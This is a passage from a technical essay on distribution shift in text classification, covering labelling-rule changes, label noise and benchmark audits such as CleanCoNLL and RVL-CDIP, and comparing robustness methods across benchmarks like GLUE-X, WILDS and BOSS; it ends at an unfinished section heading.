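Including the guidelines in the input avoids the conflict because it turns a shift in the labelling rule into an input shift. Hupkes and colleagues suggest doing the same with the task or domain. The results from Sainz and colleagues support this, since their smallest model followed both rules, scoring 88.1 on ACE05 and 92.8 on CoNLL-2003. A version without the guidelines did just as well, with 89.1 and 92.9, but it still received each dataset's list of types. That list or the style of the text was probably enough to show which rule applied, so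 the indicator can be very simple if the model has trained on both rules. A new rule has to be explained, and the model has to follow the explanation even when it contradicts the label's usual meaning. GPT-3.5's low scores show that putting the guidelines in the prompt doesn't guarantee this.

### One class or several?

The case for a single output class is that after any of these changes, the model's answers no longer suit the task. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* groups new entity types with new labels in grammatical parsing, question answering and translation. Hupkes and colleagues also treat a new set of labels as an extreme kind of labelling-rule shift, as when a model moves from predicting words to marking parts of speech. They describe two remedies for both, training the model further or stating the task in the input. Prompting strengthens this argument,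 because a few sentences of instructions can either introduce a new entity type or redefine an old one.

The argument doesn't extend to label proportions. A developer could write "one review in five is positive" in the prompt, but would first have to estimate that figure, and the meaning of "positive" hasn't changed. The survey also leaves label proportions out of its output class. The argument doesn't extend to classes that nobody has thought of either, because a developer can't describe them.

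The mathematics is another reason to separate them. Black-box shift estimation multiplies each class's old share by a weight, and no such weight exists for a class that was absent from training. When only a definition changes, each class may stay as common as before while the answers to particular texts change. The correct weights would then all be 1 and would fix nothing. A developer who applied the method to every "output shift" would get a believable but wrong figure for both the car reviews and the mixed ones.

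When a model takes instructions, it makes sense to group new label sets with new label definitions, and to treat changes in label proportions and unforeseen classes separately. That grouping is doubtful for a conventional classifier, because a new class requires an extra output and examples to train it, while a new definition requires someone to recheck the old labels.

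## Is label noise a distribution shift?

Sometimes an annotator records the wrong label even though the label's definition hasn't changed. In CoNLL-2003, for example, someone tagged the company William Hill as a person. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* treats such mistakes as a kind of data variance, alongside changes in the texts and the label set, but Hupkes and colleagues have no category for these mistakes.

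By the formulas alone, label noise is a labelling-rule shift. Let y be the correct label for a text x and ỹ the recorded one. A model learns p(ỹ|x) from its training data, but its users judge it by p(y|x), and the two differ if the annotators made mistakes.

The argument against treating label noise as a distribution shift is that the task stays the same and only the recorded labels are wrong. When a client decides that pronouns now count as people, the task changes, but the old labels were correct under the old rule. A label that marks the bookmaker William Hill as a person is wrong under any rule. Correcting it repairs the old data, whereas a new rule calls for a new model.

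Whether label noise is a distribution shift depends on which distributions one compares. If the same careless annotators label both the training set and the test set, the recorded labels in the two sets follow the same distribution, so there is no shift between them, though both differ from the true labels. Noise in training labels can harm the model, while noise in test labels makes the evaluation less accurate, and either problem can occur without the other.

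### Three kinds of noise

A noise transition matrix, T, gives the probability of each recorded label for each correct one:

T_ij = p(ỹ = j | y = i)

If annotators flip 20% of all labels in a two-class task, the matrix is:

| Correct label | Recorded as positive | Recorded as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 0.8 |

This is uniform noise, in which every label is equally likely to be wrong and every wrong answer is equally likely. In class-dependent noise, some confusions are more common than others. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the example of a tiger, which an annotator is more likely to label "cheetah" than "CD player". In text-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake also depends on the text. Annotators probably misjudge ironic praise more often than plain praise,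 although both are positive. No single matrix can describe this, because each text x has its own:

p(ỹ = j | x) = Σ T_ij(x) p(y = i | x)

where the sum runs over the correct labels i.

### Flipped labels in the film reviews

With correct labels, the film-review classifier that relies on the word "unpredictable" is right 74% of the time. The table shows what a classifier would learn from three noisy versions of the training labels, given enough reviews.

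| | Correct labels | 20% of all labels flipped | 40% of positives recorded as negative | 75% of positives with the word recorded as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded positive, with the word | 80% | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Recorded positive, without the word | 30% | 38% | 18% | 30% |
| Best rule for the recorded labels | Positive if the word occurs | Positive if the word occurs | Always negative | Always negative |
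| True accuracy of that rule | 74% | 74% | 50% | 50% |

Uniform noise moves both shares towards 50%, but neither crosses it, so the best rule stays the same. Class-dependent noise pushes the first share below 50%, from 80% to 48%, and the classifier loses 24 points. A developer who knew the noise rate could recover the original 80% by dividing 48% by 0.6.

The last column shows text-dependent noise. Its recorded shares are the same as those of the car reviews, where "unpredictable" really is a complaint, so nobody could tell from the data whether the annotators had misread film reviews or correctly labelled car reviews. Telling noise from a new labelling rule requires knowing the correct labels.

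Noise in the test labels leaves the classifier alone and changes its score. If a is its true accuracy and annotators flip a share e of the test labels in a two-class task, then

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 20% of labels flipped, the classifier that is 74% accurate on clean labels scores 64.4%, because it loses credit for some right answers and gains credit for a few wrong ones. A perfect classifier would score 80%. Uniform noise shrinks the gap between any two classifiers but doesn't change their ranking.

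Class-dependent noise can change which classifier scores best. Suppose annotators record 40% of positive reviews as negative in both the training and test sets. The classifier that uses the word now scores 68.4%, while a program that always answers "negative" scores 70%. A developer would choose the program, even though it is right only half the time. Both sets contain the same kind of mistakes, so there is no shift between them that would reveal the problem.

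### What corrections did to CoNLL-2003

CoNLL-2003 shows both kinds of harm in real data. In *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) corrected 7.0% of its labels and 9.4% of those in the test set. They linked names to Wikipedia pages, which showed, for example, whether "JAPAN" in a sports report meant the country or its football team. They also trained models on sentences that lacked certain names, had them label the sentences that contained those names, and checked every disagreement by hand.

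They then trained and tested several name recognisers on the old and new versions. One of them, FLERT, rose from 93.9 to 97.0 F1. When two annotators examined 100 of its apparent errors on the original data, they found that 47% were correct predictions counted as errors because the test labels were wrong. On the corrected data, this share fell to 6%. The annotators had also corrected the labels, so they were not independent judges, but a drop that large is hard to explain by bias.

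Because both training and test labels changed, the three-point gain doesn't show which change mattered more. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) kept the corrected test labels fixed and varied only the training labels, using 5,885 of the same news sentences. A model trained on corrected labels scored 94.0 F1, and one trained on the original expert labels scored 89.8.

They also tested whether simulated noise is a fair substitute for real mistakes. For each real source of labels, they measured how often each class was mislabeled as another, then introduced random mistakes at the same rates. This keeps the transition matrix but removes the link between the mistakes and the text.

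| Source of the training labels | Real noise | F1 | Simulated noise | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (the original labels) | 5.5% | 89.8 | 5.9% | 93.7 |
| Crowdworkers, best available answer | 15.3% | 86.7 | 17.9% | 88.9 |
| Crowdworkers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 41.3% | 72.4 |
| Matching against lists of known names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 39.2% | 74.5 |
| Rules and other models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 41.2% | 63.1 |
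| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 47.2% | 68.6 |

Real noise harmed performance more than simulated noise in five of the six cases, even though the simulated labels contained slightly more mistakes. The difference was most striking for the expert labels, where simulated noise at about the same rate had almost no effect. This is probably because real mistakes follow patterns. An annotator who mistakes one football team for a country will probably repeat the mistake, and a model can learn to make it too. In longer training runs, models trained with simulated noise learned the correct labels before memorising the mistakes, while models trained with real noise fitted the mistakes from the start. Experiments with randomly flipped labels therefore tend to make models look more robust than they are.

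Some of the 4.2 points lost to the expert labels may not be due to mistakes. Rücker and Akbik label named airports as organisations, even in "the flight to Atlanta", and admit that a reader might call Atlanta a place there. A model that learned another convention would lose points for following it, which is an ordinary labelling-rule shift. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, reviewed earlier attempts to correct the labels and released another corrected test set, so there are now several versions of the correct answers.

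### Audits of test sets

Northcutt and colleagues made the first broad survey of wrong test labels. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious examples in ten image, text and audio datasets. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged example selected for checking. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the datasets. Correcting or removing the errors did not change the ranking of image models on ImageNet. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that agreed most often with the original labels fell from first of 34 to 29th when scored on the corrected labels, and the model ranked last rose to first. Some reversal was inevitable, because a model can't match both the original and the corrected label for the same image, but the result also suggests that the larger models had learned the annotators' habits.

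Later audits found much higher error rates in some language-model benchmarks. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They found problems with about 5% of the questions in GSM8K (school maths problems) and up to 30% of those in reading comprehension benchmarks. A crowdworker had created one flawed SQuAD 2.0 question, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by changing "is" to "isn't". On most of the benchmarks, flawed questions or labels accounted for more than half of the models' failures.

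Yet the other failures were real model errors. For example, most models, including o3-mini, couldn't work out what "got full of ink" when someone stirred coffee with a pen. Developers had been retiring such benchmarks once models scored around 95%, because they assumed that only label noise remained, and this hid mistakes on easy questions. The models tested date from January 2025, so newer ones may not make these particular mistakes.

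Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for wrong labels by comparing strong and weak models. If a label is right, stronger models should match it more often, even on a hard question. If it is wrong, they should match it less often. The method describes the chance that a model of ability θ matches the label of a given question as

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

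where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance that a very weak model matches the label. The remaining term, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model does. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, with d = 1 and with d = 0, and flag it if the second fit is better.

They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong. It did so by combining the outputs of several strong models, so the check shares some of the method's assumptions. A mistake common to all strong models could lead both the method and the check to treat a correct label as wrong. Many of the wrong labels came from earlier datasets that benchmark makers had reused without checking.

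Wrong labels don't always affect which model scores best. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit by Claude Opus 5.5 led to the removal of 125 medical questions with doubtful answer keys. All twelve models gained two to three points, and their order changed only where two had been tied. But *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers choosing a word's meaning in context, argues that wrong labels now decide the order of leading systems that are within a point of one another. Reviewers corrected 211 of the 363 labels that a panel of models had flagged, and on those 211 GPT-5.5 gained 190 right answers and lost 5. The gain is so large partly because models had already flagged these labels. It is still good evidence that GPT-5.5 had not simply memorised the published answers, because a model that had would have lost points.

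Label noise in test data matters most for distribution shifts when one test set has more of it than another. If the old film reviews are labelled correctly and 20% of the labels on a new set are flipped, the classifier's score falls from 74% to 64.4% even if the reviews are otherwise alike, which would look like a failure to generalise.

Label noise is a particular danger for benchmarks made of examples that earlier models got wrong. Suppose 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, and a model misses all of those examples and 5% of the rest. In a "hard" test set built from the model's failures, 38% of the labels will be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied ImageNet-Hard, an image benchmark of this type. Correcting its labels moved the effective robustness of 22 models from −3.7 points to +2.1, from less robust than expected to more robust. On the half of the ImageNet images that people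 had corrected, the figure rose from −12.5 to −8.4, so noise explained only part of the gap there. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on text, but DynaSent and other benchmarks designed to make models fail are worth checking in the same way.

### A dataset without definitions

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo, invoice and budget. Its makers never published category definitions. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) therefore began by writing their own. They read 16,000 pages to see what each category contained, and settled unclear cases by counting. Cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoices, so they assigned cheques to budget.

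Seven students then spent about two years checking every page against these definitions. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, in three different ways:

- 5.2% of pages fitted none of the 16 categories.
- 3.8% belonged in another category.
- 1.5% fitted two or more categories equally well.

The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, many of which were really memos.

The best published model had scored 98.8% on this dataset. With so many wrong labels, a model can reach that score only by reproducing most of the mistakes. Larson and Leach tested this with LayoutLMv3, which reads both the text and the image of a page. On the 1,166 test pages whose labels they had changed, the model gave the old label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%. Models can reproduce the wrong labels partly because most pages carry identification codes from the lawsuits, which reveal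 where in the archive a page came from. Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered scores far more on the pages with doubtful labels than on the others, because the models had been using the codes to guess labels that the page itself didn't support.

Those learned patterns made the models perform worse on documents from other sources. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 newer pages that clearly belonged to the existing categories, and compared models trained on the original labels with models trained on the corrected ones.

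| Model | Test pages, original labels | New sources, trained on original labels | New sources, trained on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image only) | 90.9 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| DiT (image only) | 92.8 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| BERT (text only) | 92.3 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text and image) | 94.8 | 83.7 | 97.2 |

LayoutLMv3's 11-point drop, which a researcher would have blamed on the new sources before the audit, almost disappeared after the model was retrained on corrected labels. Nearly all of the improvement came from handwritten pages, so it doesn't show that noise had weakened the model everywhere. Larson and Leach also labelled the new pages by their own definitions, which favours models trained on labels that follow the same definitions. Even so, noise in the training data had made an input shift look much worse than it was.

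The missing definitions also misled researchers who study unfamiliar inputs. Gu and colleagues used receipts as examples of documents outside the 16 categories, and Sheikh and colleagues used business cards. The audit found that RVL-CDIP already files receipts under budget and business cards under résumé, which neither group could have known without written definitions. A classifier that confidently labelled a receipt "budget" would have followed the dataset's own practice but lost marks for failing to abstain. The receipts belonged to an existing class, even though they may well have come from a new source.

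### When better models generalise worse

The identification codes in RVL-CDIP are nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task but let a model memorise wrong labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* explains how this can reverse the usual pattern in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data.

If a glowing film review is labelled "negative", its praise can't explain the label, so a model that must fit every training example has to use something else, such as the name of a minor actor. One such association does little harm on similar reviews, where the name is rare. But a model that memorises thousands of wrong labels learns thousands of these associations, and reviews from a new source may contain many of the names.

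The paper works this out for a linear classifier, which answers "positive" when a weighted sum of the features, w·x, is above zero. A shift δ changes only the nuisance features, so the sum becomes

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

Suppose a positive review has a sum of 1, each nuisance feature in use has a weight of 0.05, and the shift lowers each feature's value by 0.5. With 10 such features, the sum falls to 0.75 and the answer is still right, but with 50 it falls to −0.25 and the answer flips. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the chance of a mistake approaches 1 as the number of nuisance features in use grows. The main ones are that the features' weights are not too small, the shift tends to push against them, and the original sums were not far above zero.

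More data doesn't solve the problem, because a larger dataset with the same noise rate has more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, adding noisy examples raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. The researchers also trained over 400 models on satellite images, after introducing a misleading link between region and label and corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised every training label, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The two rose together when the labels were clean and, less closely, when models had not fitted all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

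None of these experiments used text, and a noise level of 0.5 is far above that of most datasets. The RVL-CDIP results fit the explanation but don't show the reversal. Stopping training early may also help less with real annotation mistakes. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that even stopping at the best possible point raised average F1 by less than one point, presumably because their models learned the mistakes from the beginning.

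### Is a minority label an error?

All of these audits assume that someone can say which label is correct, which is often doubtful for film reviews. Northcutt and colleagues counted 725 errors among the 25,000 IMDb test reviews (2.9%), treating a label as an error whenever fewer than three of five crowdworkers agreed with it. In 173 cases, a majority chose the opposite label, so clear mistakes make up about 0.7% of the test reviews. The other 552 had no majority for any answer, which means that most of the counted errors are reviews that people can't agree on.

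AI judges also disagree about which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Among 450 suspicious test pairs, one model judged 191 of the human choices to be wrong. At least two of three models agreed on 118 of them, and all three on only 38. The paper attributes the difference mainly to how strict each model was, so any error rate reported for such data depends on the threshold for calling a choice wrong.

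A minority label is an error if the annotator would withdraw it after a second look, perhaps because they missed a "not", pressed the wrong key or didn't know that William Hill is a company. It is a legitimate reading if they understood the text and the instructions and would still choose it. The two can't be told apart from a single vote count, because a 4–1 split could come from one careless annotator or one thoughtful dissenter. Asking the same people again would help, because they should repeat most of their considered opinions but few of their careless mistakes.

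Written instructions can settle some disagreements, but only by choosing a rule. When Rücker and Akbik's two annotators first checked suspicious names, they agreed on 79.3% of them, and the team then refined its guidelines. Once airports count as organisations under the guidelines, labelling "Atlanta" as a place in "the flight to Atlanta" is an error, although it was a reasonable answer before. The same is true of a cheque filed under invoice in RVL-CDIP. Counting such labels as noise makes sense when the aim is a consistent dataset, but is unfair to the original annotators, who had no such rule to follow.

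When no rule can settle which label is correct, researchers have several options. Vendrow and colleagues remove ambiguous questions, which makes every remaining failure meaningful but means the test no longer measures how models handle doubtful cases. Rücker and Akbik allowed a verdict of "both correct" when they reviewed a model's errors. Land and Bikel suggest that pairs of nearly equal answers may still be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test questions. A dataset can also keep all the votes. If three of five readers call a review positive, its label would be 60% positive, and a model would be right to be unsure about it.

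Keeping each annotator's vote matters most when annotators disagree along group lines. Suppose two of ten annotators belong to the group that a comment mentions, and they read it as friendly while the other eight call it abusive. Taking the majority vote labels the comment "abusive" and discards the other two votes as noise. A developer who then uses the model on that group's own forum has lost the only evidence that could have helped predict the labelling-rule shift there.

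## Does the type of shift tell you which benchmark and method to use?

The table matches each type of shift with tests and methods, for developers who know what kind of shift to expect. Three large benchmarks offer tests on text. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds new test sets to the tasks in GLUE, *WILDS* (2020) collects shifts from real applications, and BOSS (Yuan and colleagues) covers five language tasks.

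| What changes | What should stay the same | Tests for text | Methods meant for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texts | The right label for each text | Most of GLUE-X and BOSS; Amazon reviews in WILDS | Data augmentation, domain-adversarial training |
| How a shortcut relates to the label | The right label for each full text | HANS; contrast sets; CivilComments in WILDS | Counterfactual augmentation, group DRO, invariant risk minimisation |
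| The label proportions | The texts within each class | Ordinary test sets, resampled | Reweighting by the estimated proportions |
| The labelling rule | The mix of texts | Datasets with different guidelines, such as ACE05 and CoNLL-2003 | New labels, or the rule added to the input |
| The label set | The meaning of the old classes | CLINC150; benchmarks for new entity types | Descriptions of the new classes, open-set detection |
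| The recorded labels (noise) | The correct labels | NoiseBench | Noise-robust losses, filtering, relabelling |

The same method can be used for more than one type of shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* notes that methods for different problems are often similar, and that researchers have used counterfactual examples against both spurious features and annotation artefacts. To judge whether the type matters, we need to know what each method does.

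### How the methods work

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss on the training examples, so a model gains from any pattern in them. Suppose most reviews that mention a director called Jonny are positive. The model may then treat the name as praise. In counterfactual data augmentation, people or programs edit a training example just enough to change its right label and add the result to the training set. "Jonny's movies are great" becomes "Jonny's movies are dull", with the label "negative". If x′ and y′ are the edited text and its label, training minimises

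Σ [ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ℓ(x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ)]

Each pair contains the name once with each label, so the name no longer helps predict the label. The edits can introduce new shortcuts, for instance if the editors use "dull" every time.

Domain-adversarial training requires no new labels, only unlabelled texts from the new source. An encoder, h, turns each text into a list of numbers. From those numbers, one classifier, c, predicts the label and another, d, guesses the source. The three parts train together on

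min over h and c, max over d: L_label − λ L_source

where L_label is the loss of c, L_source is the loss of d, and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign makes the encoder learn to hide the source from d.

Training an encoder to make old and new reviews indistinguishable can backfire if the label proportions have changed, even when the training works as intended. Suppose half of the old reviews are positive but only a fifth of the new ones are. A classifier using that encoder must label the same share of reviews, s, positive in both collections. Its error rate is at least |s − 0.5| on the old reviews and |s − 0.2| on the new ones, so the two rates add up to at least 30 percentage points for any s.

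Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates on the group where the model does worst. Developers sort the training examples into groups, such as toxic and harmless comments that do or don't mention a religion. Training then minimises the largest group loss:

min over models, max over g: E[ℓ(x, y) | group g]

After each batch, group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a group that makes up 90% of the data and 0.8 on the rest, while a second has losses of 0.25 and 0.3. Ordinary training favours the first model because its average loss is 0.17, compared with 0.255 for the second. Group DRO favours the second because its average loss can't exceed 0.3, however the group sizes change. That guarantee covers only the groups the developer identified, and it no longer holds if the texts or labels within a group change.

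Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses training data from several environments, such as different review websites. It looks for a representation of the text, Φ, for which a single classifier, w, is the best choice in every environment e:

min Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) for every e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Suppose 85% of reviews containing "beautifully" are positive on each of two sites, but the share for "popcorn" is 90% on one site and 40% on the other. A classifier that used "popcorn" would need different weights on the two sites, so the representation should leave the word out. In practice, developers usually replace the strict condition with a penalty on how steeply each environment's loss changes as w changes. If the share for "popcorn" is the same on every training site, IRM can't identify the word as a shortcut.

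For label noise, developers can build the annotators' mistakes into the loss. Let p(i|x) be the model's probability that i is the correct label, and T the noise transition matrix. If the recorded label is ỹ, the corrected loss is

−log Σᵢ p(i|x) T(i, ỹ)

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a review being positive, annotators flip 20% of labels, and the recorded label is "negative". The probability of that recorded label is 0.26 (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), so the loss is 1.35 rather than the usual 2.30, a smaller penalty because the label may be wrong. Filtering is a cruder method in which developers train a model, delete the examples with the highest losses, and train again.

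Some methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts give more weight to examples with high losses instead of filtering them out. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* describes one that trains a model twice and gives these examples more weight the second time, since they may contradict a shortcut. If the losses are high because the labels are wrong, the model learns the mistakes. But filtering correctly labelled data may delete the examples that contradict the shortcut. A developer can't choose between the methods from the losses alone and has to read some of the examples.

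### What GLUE-X, WILDS and BOSS leave out

GLUE-X keeps the training data for eight GLUE tasks and adds 15 test datasets. For example, a sentiment model trained on SST-2's film-review sentences is tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. Every test set must have the same types of label as the training set, so GLUE-X cannot test how models handle new classes.

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) describes two text datasets from WILDS whose main scores measure accuracy for people a model serves poorly. In the Amazon dataset, a model learns to predict star ratings from the reviews of 5,008 customers and is tested on reviews from 1,334 others. The main score is the accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile, since an average could be high even if the model did poorly for some customers. In CivilComments,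 the main score is the accuracy on the demographic group where the model does worst.

For BOSS, Yuan and colleagues chose a large, varied training set for each task. They then looked for test sets that came from other sources, had low similarity to the training texts, and clearly lowered a model's performance. For sentiment, they left IMDb and Yelp, where the Amazon-trained model had done well, out of the final selection.

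These benchmarks were not designed to test label noise, new classes or new label proportions, though some test sets may still have different label proportions or annotation rules.

The selection rules also make input shifts look more harmful than they usually are. *WILDS* includes only shifts that substantially lower performance, and mentions others it left out because they did no appreciable harm. A developer therefore can't use the average drop on WILDS or BOSS to predict the drop on a new website. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) finds that a model can be robust to one degree of shift but not to another, and points out that most benchmarks test only one degree of shift per dataset.

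GLUE-X shows how much results can vary within one type of shift. In 2022, people averaged 80.1% on its new test sets, and the best of the fine-tuned models, ELECTRA-large, averaged 74.6%. That gap is out of date because current models are far stronger, but the differences between tasks are still instructive. ELECTRA-large beat people on sentiment, by 94.7 to 92.4, but scored only 37.9 on judging whether sentences were grammatical, where people scored 59.0. (On that task, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.) Both tests would come under "input shift" in the table.

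### Did robustness methods beat plain fine-tuning?

Yuan and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with five robustness methods. The table shows the three methods they applied to all five tasks, with scores averaged over the new test sets.

| Task and training data | New test sets | Plain fine-tuning | FreeLB | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST | 57.5 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 57.7 |
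| Toxicity, CivilComments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | 63.4 | 64.6 | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| Inference, MultiNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | 45.5 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Named entities, Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | 54.2 | 55.1 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Question answering, SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | 50.8 | 51.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |

FreeLB slightly changes the numbers that represent each word in ways that raise the loss, and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. Label smoothing treats each recorded label as slightly uncertain, and focal loss gives more weight to hard examples. FreeLB was the best of the five methods, but it improved only 9 of the 15 scores and added 0.9 points on average.

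The other two methods did worse. EDA, which randomly replaces, inserts, moves and deletes words, lowered the averages for sentiment and inference. Its toxicity scores are identical to those of plain fine-tuning, probably because of a copying error. The ensemble method trains the main model alongside one that captures shortcuts. It lowered every score except the one on SemEval.

FreeLB's largest gain, from 57.5 to 63.6, was on AdvCivil, which consists of comments with small alterations meant to fool a model. Such alterations are similar to what FreeLB trains for. It gained nothing on ANLI or AdversarialQA, where people wrote new examples to defeat models. All three datasets are called "adversarial", so the name of the shift type is too broad to tell you which method to use.

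These results don't settle whether the methods in the first table work. BOSS did not test group DRO, IRM, domain-adversarial training or counterfactual augmentation.

Changing the model made more difference than changing the training method. Yuan and colleagues also prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, with a few examples from each training set.

| Task | Small fine-tuned model, familiar data | Prompted model, familiar data | Small fine-tuned model, new data | Prompted model, new data |
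|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Named entities | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models scored higher on all the familiar data, and the prompted model scored higher on the new data in every task except named entity recognition. The paper gives two different toxicity averages for plain fine-tuning, 59.6 and 63.4, but the prompted model scored above both. Fine-tuning a larger T5 model, with 3 billion parameters, raised the inference average to 51.9, a much bigger gain than FreeLB's.

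Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the prompted model's advantage may come from having seen the test data in pretraining. Examples from the new source also did not reliably help. On sentiment, text-davinci-003 averaged 73.7 with Amazon examples and 71.6 with examples from each test set's own source. On question answering, examples from the new source worked better, perhaps because they showed the model the expected style of question.

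### When several shifts happen at once

The most direct test of matching methods to types of shift uses images. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) evaluated 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, using over 100,000 models. They created three types of shift by choosing which images to train on. If the task is to name a shape, for example, the training images might include almost only red squares among the squares (a shortcut), few red shapes, or no blue shapes. They also combined these shifts and added three real-world datasets. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

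| Method | Intended for | Controlled shifts, no pretraining | Controlled shifts, pretrained | Real-world data, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet18 | – | 62.4 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| Standard image augmentation (4 methods) | Unseen values | 69.8 | 83.7 | 68.3 |
| De-biasing (3 methods) | Shortcuts | 64.7 | 77.8 | 61.5 |
| Group DRO | Rare values | 63.3 | 81.2 | 64.4 |
| IRM | All three | 59.8 | 80.3 | 57.9 |

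Pretraining improved the plain model by 19 points on the controlled shifts, more than any of the special methods. Simple augmentation, such as random changes to an image's colour or position, also did well, but on the real-world data it did so only with pretraining. Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helped with one type of shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one. Shortcuts lowered performance the most, and adding another shift to a shortcut made little further difference.

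These averages could hide a method that works very well on the type of shift it is meant for and poorly on others. An earlier image study by Wiles and colleagues (2022), which supplied the three types, found that pretraining and augmentation helped in many settings but that the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. The two studies agree on what to try first, but the image study's results are more compatible with choosing a method by type of shift.

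Neither result necessarily applies to language. Changing one word in a review can reverse its label, whereas a picture of a dog still shows a dog after it is moved or recoloured. One image result has already failed on text. Under large shifts, image models sometimes do better if developers train only the final layer and leave the pretrained features unchanged. On natural language inference, *GLUE-X* found that this lowered accuracy on both familiar and new data. Training the final layer first and then the whole model helped slightly.

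### Using the types as a test plan

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used types of difficulty to test a method rather than to choose one. They studied probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something about a text from a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing the text). A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret these features, so the researchers hoped that probes built on them would do better in difficult conditions. They compared these probes with logistic regression and other simple methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks.

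| Condition | How the researchers created it | Effect of using autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Balanced classes, up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly lower average score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
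| Input shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the unbalanced condition, the training and test sets had the same label proportions, so it isn't a label-proportion shift. The input shifts included translated texts, altered names, cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two test sets from GLUE-X.

Knowing the type of shift helped the researchers design a fair comparison. In the first three conditions, they chose the best method for each task by its score on held-out data. That score was a less reliable guide in the other two conditions, because the held-out labels were also noisy under label noise, and the held-out texts were unlike the test texts under input shift. For those conditions, they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. Developers who choose a method by its score on held-out training data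 face the same problem.

The type of shift didn't explain why the probes failed, however. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single autoencoder feature did this almost perfectly on English texts, scoring 0.99 (0.5 is chance), but scored 0.64 on French texts. The feature responded to the right phrase, so it wasn't a shortcut, but it worked well only in English. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant produced only small gains, so a method aimed at shortcuts would have left most of the problem unsolved.

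The researchers also used the autoencoder to find label noise in CoLA, a set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same noise using logistic regression. CoLA is also the training set for the grammar task in GLUE-X, so noisy labels may have contributed to ELECTRA-large's low score on that task.

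*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that 54% of the probe papers it surveyed tested only one type of shift, and 61% left out strong supervised baselines. A method can seem suited to one type of shift only because nobody has tested it on others or compared it with a good simple alternative.

### Match the method or improve the model?

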